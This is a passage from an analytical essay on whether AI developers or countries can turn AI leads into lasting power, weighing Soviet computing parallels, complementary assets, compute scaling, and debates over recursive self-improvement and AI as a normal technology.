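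The Chinese government has made diffusion an explicit goal. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ding's theory suggests this is the right goal, but it is unclear whether officials can achieve it by setting targets, as the Soviet Union did for its computer factories. A company can report that it has adopted AI without getting any use out of it.

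### How far the Soviet comparison goes

China's AI industry resembles Soviet computing mainly in its shortage of chips. The Soviet Union had good computer designers who lacked integrated circuits, and China has good AI researchers who lack advanced processors. In both cases, the United States and its allies restricted sales of the products and of the equipment for making them. McGuire's estimate that Huawei made 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia is even the same ratio, 20 to one, that the CIA estimated for American and Soviet computers in 1970. (China is better off than this suggests, because it also uses imported and rented chips.)

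Distillation resembles the Soviet decision to copy IBM in that a developer that learns from another company's finished model starts out behind it. But a Chinese developer can distill a model in months and then add its own improvements, while the Soviet Union needed years to copy a computer and produced a worse one.

China doesn't have most of the Soviet Union's other problems. Soviet factories met their targets whether or not the customer's computer worked, while Alibaba and Moonshot lose users if their models are bad. The Soviet Union had too few programmers and about 40 incompatible kinds of computer, whereas China has millions of programmers, who use much the same software tools as Americans. Hardly any American businesses ran on Soviet computers, but Airbnb now uses Chinese models to answer its customers.

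China also has many capable competitors instead of one national plan. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. If sanctions or bad decisions cripple one, others can take its place, whereas no other institute could replace the one that designed the Soviet copies of IBM machines. But they all need chips, so having more developers may leave each with less compute.

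World trade has given China most of the suppliers that Soviet engineers lacked. A Chinese company can easily buy circuit boards, power supplies, cooling equipment and cheap electronics, usually from another Chinese company. The most important exception is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines commercially, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

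## Whether advanced AI can supply the assets its owner lacks

An advanced AI model might do some of the work of building the complementary assets its owner lacks. The technologies in the historical cases could not do this. EMI's CT scanner could not recruit a sales force, and Soviet computers could not set up a factory for disk drives. If AI can do some of this work, a developer without complementary assets is in a better position than EMI was, and the historical cases may be a poor guide to AI. They may also be a poor guide because Teece's theory explains who profits from an invention, and profit is only part of power.

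### Where profit and power come apart

Some powerful uses of a technology earn no money. Britain gave the magnetron away, and Microsoft gave away its browser to protect Windows. A very profitable company can also be weak against an opponent that doesn't need its money. Power requires income, but also legal authority, protection from force, and the cooperation of people who could refuse it. Governments control much of the legal authority and protection, and they can regulate an AI developer, buy from it on their own terms, or take it over.

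In Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, for example, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries. A few days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. That would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

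Anthropic sued over the blacklisting. By May two courts had ruled differently, leaving the company unable to sign new defense contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A judge blocked the blacklisting in August, but Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) then quoted a Pentagon official saying Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. A second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court.

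The disputed contract was worth $200 million, a little more than Anthropic's daily revenue that summer. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the dispute did no obvious harm to its profits. But Anthropic could not use that revenue to make the Pentagon accept its terms. The Pentagon's power was also limited, since Anthropic could take it to court and win at least part of the case.

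A takeover would go further. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, American officials consider nationalizing the leading developer, but advisers persuade the president that this would destroy what makes it valuable. That argument is good while progress depends on researchers who can quit, but it gets weaker as AI does more of the research. Later in the scenario, the government's security rules force out some of the developer's staff, and their loss does only limited harm because the AI can do most of their work. Automation could therefore remove one of a developer's protections against its own government.

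### Which assets AI can supply

AI supplies software better than any other asset. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code does not directly measure progress, however. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

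Outsiders' estimates are lower still. In a mid-2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes programmers at leading developers about twice as fast. The forecast also cites a study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, which found that programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this estimate was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

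Some of the difference between code and progress comes from work that AI hasn't sped up. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 percent of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that 80 percent instantly, the whole job goes only 5 times as fast. At Anthropic, people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so the company now has Claude review code as well. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

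AI can do a growing part of research too. In April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

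Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, Claude's suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude can help researchers choose a direction, but few companies would put it in charge of that choice.

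This also limits how much AI can contribute to management. An AI agent can assign tasks to other agents and check their work. But employees at Anthropic now produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue, so somebody still has to decide which ones to fund.

AI can supply some of the marketing and service its owner needs, but not all. It can write advertisements and answer many customers' questions, as it does for Airbnb. But in 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which looks much like the support EMI needed in American hospitals. Having a better model also doesn't make a company's product the default on an iPhone, which is why Google pays Apple for that position.

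Factories and energy take longer to supply. An AI can help design a power plant, but workers still have to build it, and some of the parts come from suppliers with long waiting lists. Robots might eventually do the building, but they are still too unreliable. More efficient models can partly make up for a shortage of chips and electricity.

Legal authority and trust are different because an owner who lacks them needs something other than intelligence. An AI can draft a permit application but can't grant the permit. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't bring an election forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A developer might use AI to lobby for faster permits, but opponents can use it too.

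AI can supply a complementary asset that a company lacks, but it can also supply the same asset to the company's rivals. If every company can rent an excellent AI programmer for a few dollars an hour, programming becomes what Teece called a generic asset and no longer gives anyone an advantage. The assets that AI can't supply then become more valuable, as the sales network did in the bargaining example. A developer gains a lasting advantage from AI labor only if it has better AI than its rivals, or more of it.

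### How much extra copies are worth

A simple formula compares better AI with more AI:

output = model quality × (number of copies)^λ

Model quality here means how much one copy can produce. The exponent λ measures how well copies work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many copies do twice as much, but at lower values they increasingly duplicate each other's work.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has ten times the compute and can run ten times as many copies. Its advantage is 10^λ, and a rival needs a model better by the same factor to keep up. To turn that factor into time, suppose also that model quality doubles every six months. (That rate is made up, and benchmark scores don't measure quality in this sense.)

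| λ | Advantage from ten times the copies | Lead in model quality that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 months |

The value of λ depends on the job. For answering customers, it is close to 1, because each copy can talk to a different person. When copies search for a single answer, λ falls as their number grows, because once one copy finds the answer, the others add nothing. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof. Ten copies have a 9.6 percent chance, nearly ten times that of one copy, so λ is almost 1. But going from 100 copies to 1,000 raises the chance from 63 percent to nearly 100, only a 1.6-fold increase, so λ is 0.2.

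In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model AI research as requiring labor and compute for experiments, weighted equally. They assume that the speed of progress scales with the combined input raised to a power λ of 0.6, but admit that they know of no good evidence for this value. In their model, a developer with ten times as much of both makes progress 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as fast, while one with ten times as many AI researchers but no extra compute for experiments goes only 10^0.3 ≈ 2 times as fast.

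The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a couple of years. If research speed scales with workforce size raised to the power of 0.3, this roughly hundredfold increase would make research about four times as fast.

The formula is also seriously limited because it treats a better model as equivalent to some number of worse ones. A thousand copies of a model that cannot do a task may be no more useful than one. If only the best model can find a way into an enemy's computers, its owner has an advantage that the rival can't match with more chips.

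### A small lead that grows

Many people who expect one developer or country to dominate think that AI will soon automate AI research. A developer with slightly better AI would then improve it faster, making it still better at research. The developer might not need salespeople or factories at the start, because the resulting AI could help it get them later.

Davidson and Houlden, who work at the research organization Forethought, model what happens once AI can replace every researcher at an AI developer. They hold compute fixed, so all further progress comes from software. Their median guess is that software would at first improve eight times as fast as it did in the early 2020s. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to software research. Each doubling of software efficiency takes

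2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where *p* is about 0.3. (This *p* is the exponent on AI labor, not the share of a job.) If *r* is above 1, doublings get quicker, and if it is below 1, they get slower.

Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* is 1.2, which makes each doubling only about 3 percent quicker than the last. Most of the early gain therefore comes from the initial jump. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

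They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. Their estimate of *r* rose from 2.8 to 4 and then fell in stages to 1.2 as they allowed for scarce compute, fixed hardware and the likelihood that improvements get harder to find. Another cut as large as the last one would put it at 0.7, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

Automating AI research could make a small lead matter more, even if progress didn't keep accelerating. Suppose one developer automates its research three months before its rival, and its software progress becomes eight times as fast. Software accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, so overall progress becomes four times as fast. When the rival automates its own research three months later, the leader has made a year's worth of ordinary progress and has much better AI.

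*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China is only two months behind the American leader in August 2027, but its AI speeds up research tenfold while the leader's speeds it up 25-fold. American officials worry that a six-month lead in cyberwarfare might leave an opponent defenseless. The scenario also includes diminishing returns. A month later, the leader has 300,000 AI researchers that each think 50 times as fast as a person, yet algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as usual because experiments need compute.

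The economic version doesn't require an attack on anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work, so that output pays for more labor, which produces more output. Larger economies then grow faster. If growth is proportional to size, output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose two countries start at 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6 and 4 percent a year. After 15 years, they reach 600 and 100. A lead of 3 to 2 has become 6 to 1, and it keeps growing.

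The leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world only if it, or its trading bloc, had more than half of the world economy, since otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought considers the difficulty of doing this the most convincing objection. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. If several American companies sold such AI, they would compete on price, and the owners of a German factory might keep most of the gains. Teece would also predict this, because the AI would be much easier to replace than the factory.

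If a small lead grows this way, close competition among models is weak evidence about future power. Several developers could be nearly equal until one automated its research before the others. The period just before that could be dangerous. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by an *AI 2027* co-author, argues that a country about to come second has a strong reason to do something drastic, such as bombing data centers, or to seek a deal. *AI 2027* also warns that a small group in control of superintelligent AI could seize power from its own government, and the group would then hold the country's dominant position.

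By late 2026, no developer showed much sign of a runaway lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking one another even though AI was writing most of the code at some developers. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a twofold speedup in programming is far from fully automated research. According to the AI Futures Project, progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as its report *AI 2027* predicted. The group has also revised its model to include the time it takes to train each new AI, which makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

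METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people move to whatever tasks AI can't yet do. When AI handles 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and at 99 percent it gets a hundred times as many. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, research would be about twice as fast at 90 percent and four times as fast at 99 percent. On these assumptions, going from 90 to 99 percent speeds up research by about the same factor as automating the first 90 percent, so a developer that is slightly better at automating the last few tasks could pull ahead late and quickly.

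### Slow institutions and physical limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this attention to research speed is misplaced. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages. Developers build a model, developers turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though this is obviously costly.

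Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so its developer can't remove them by improving its design. A hospital may distrust an AI that is better than its doctors, and a regulator may want years of data. They also think society should keep some of these limits, so their view is partly a recommendation. Their view would be a less reliable forecast if governments decided they had to remove the limits to keep up with a rival.

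Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly accepts that AI will help build better AI but doubts that this will remove the barriers to using it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with some of their opponents, narrows the disagreement. Both sides define strong AGI as AI that matches the best people at virtually everything people can do, but works faster and costs less. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can create it in a laboratory. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, which would slow its development.

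How an AI learns a job matters for a developer without complementary assets. If learning to run a factory takes years of working in factories, a developer needs access to factories before its AI can replace anyone there. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies can then bargain for a share of the gains, as drug companies did with biotechnology firms. If the AI can learn mostly from simulations and existing data, these organizations have less to offer.

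The other side has published longer replies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This objection is fair because both sides expect gradual effects in the next few years, so seeing them would not settle the argument.

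Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers can adopt AI very quickly in some fields. Programming may be the easiest, because programmers can test the result and don't need a license to use it. Adoption could stay slow in medicine and fast in software for years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

If they are right, the world probably stays multipolar, because existing governments and companies have time to adopt the technology and respond to a leader. Power could still be uneven, since a country with good hospitals, courts and engineers could use AI better than one without them. AI development could also remain concentrated. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a fast takeoff, and he still expects two or three developers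 to form an oligopoly.

### Owners of compute

Others expect the owners of the most compute to win, even if their models are no better than anyone else's. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives one of the best reasons. A model often does better work when it uses more compute on each task, for example by reasoning for longer. If developers depend on this for progress, an owner's compute will limit the quality of its models' work as well as the number of copies it can run.

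A model that needs 100 times as much compute per task can handle only 1 percent as many tasks on the same chips. The first AI that could do a particular job as well as a person might cost more than employing the person. Anyone who stole such a model or downloaded it for free would still have to pay to run it, which would limit its usefulness. Ord also cites an estimate that running a model with ten times as much compute can improve it as much as training it with three to ten times as much, though the gains tend to level off.

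More thinking isn't always the best use of compute. Suppose a method doubles the quality of each copy's work but uses ten times as much compute, so the developer can run only a tenth as many copies. At λ = 0.5, total output falls by more than a third, because 2/3.2 is about 0.63. At λ = 0.2, it rises by about a quarter. A company answering customers might prefer many copies that each use little compute, and one trying to prove a theorem might prefer a few that think for a long time, but both would benefit from more compute.

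Ord also considers a possibility that could instead favor the developer with the best research. A developer can run a model for a long time to get better answers, then train a new model to produce them quickly. If that works repeatedly, the compute used for these long runs produces lasting improvements in the model, and a small lead might grow as *AI 2027* describes. But the process uses a great deal of compute. Anthropic expects that if AI fully automates its own development, the pace will depend on compute and on how efficiently developers can use it.

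In this view, the number of independent powers depends on how many can get a large amount of compute as well as a good model. Renting compute might be enough in normal times, but the owner can refuse to renew the contract, and a government can overrule the owner. Officials in *AI 2027* consider using the Defense Production Act to give the leading developer its American competitors' data centers, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. Its Chinese rival has 10 percent.

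With equal models and a λ of 0.5, that order would raise the American developer's output from 1.4 to 2.2 times its rival's. With a λ of 0.2, the ratio would rise from about 1.1 to 1.4, and a modest improvement in the Chinese model could make up the difference. The order would have a larger effect inside the United States, where it would turn several competing developers into one that depended on the government for more than half of its compute.
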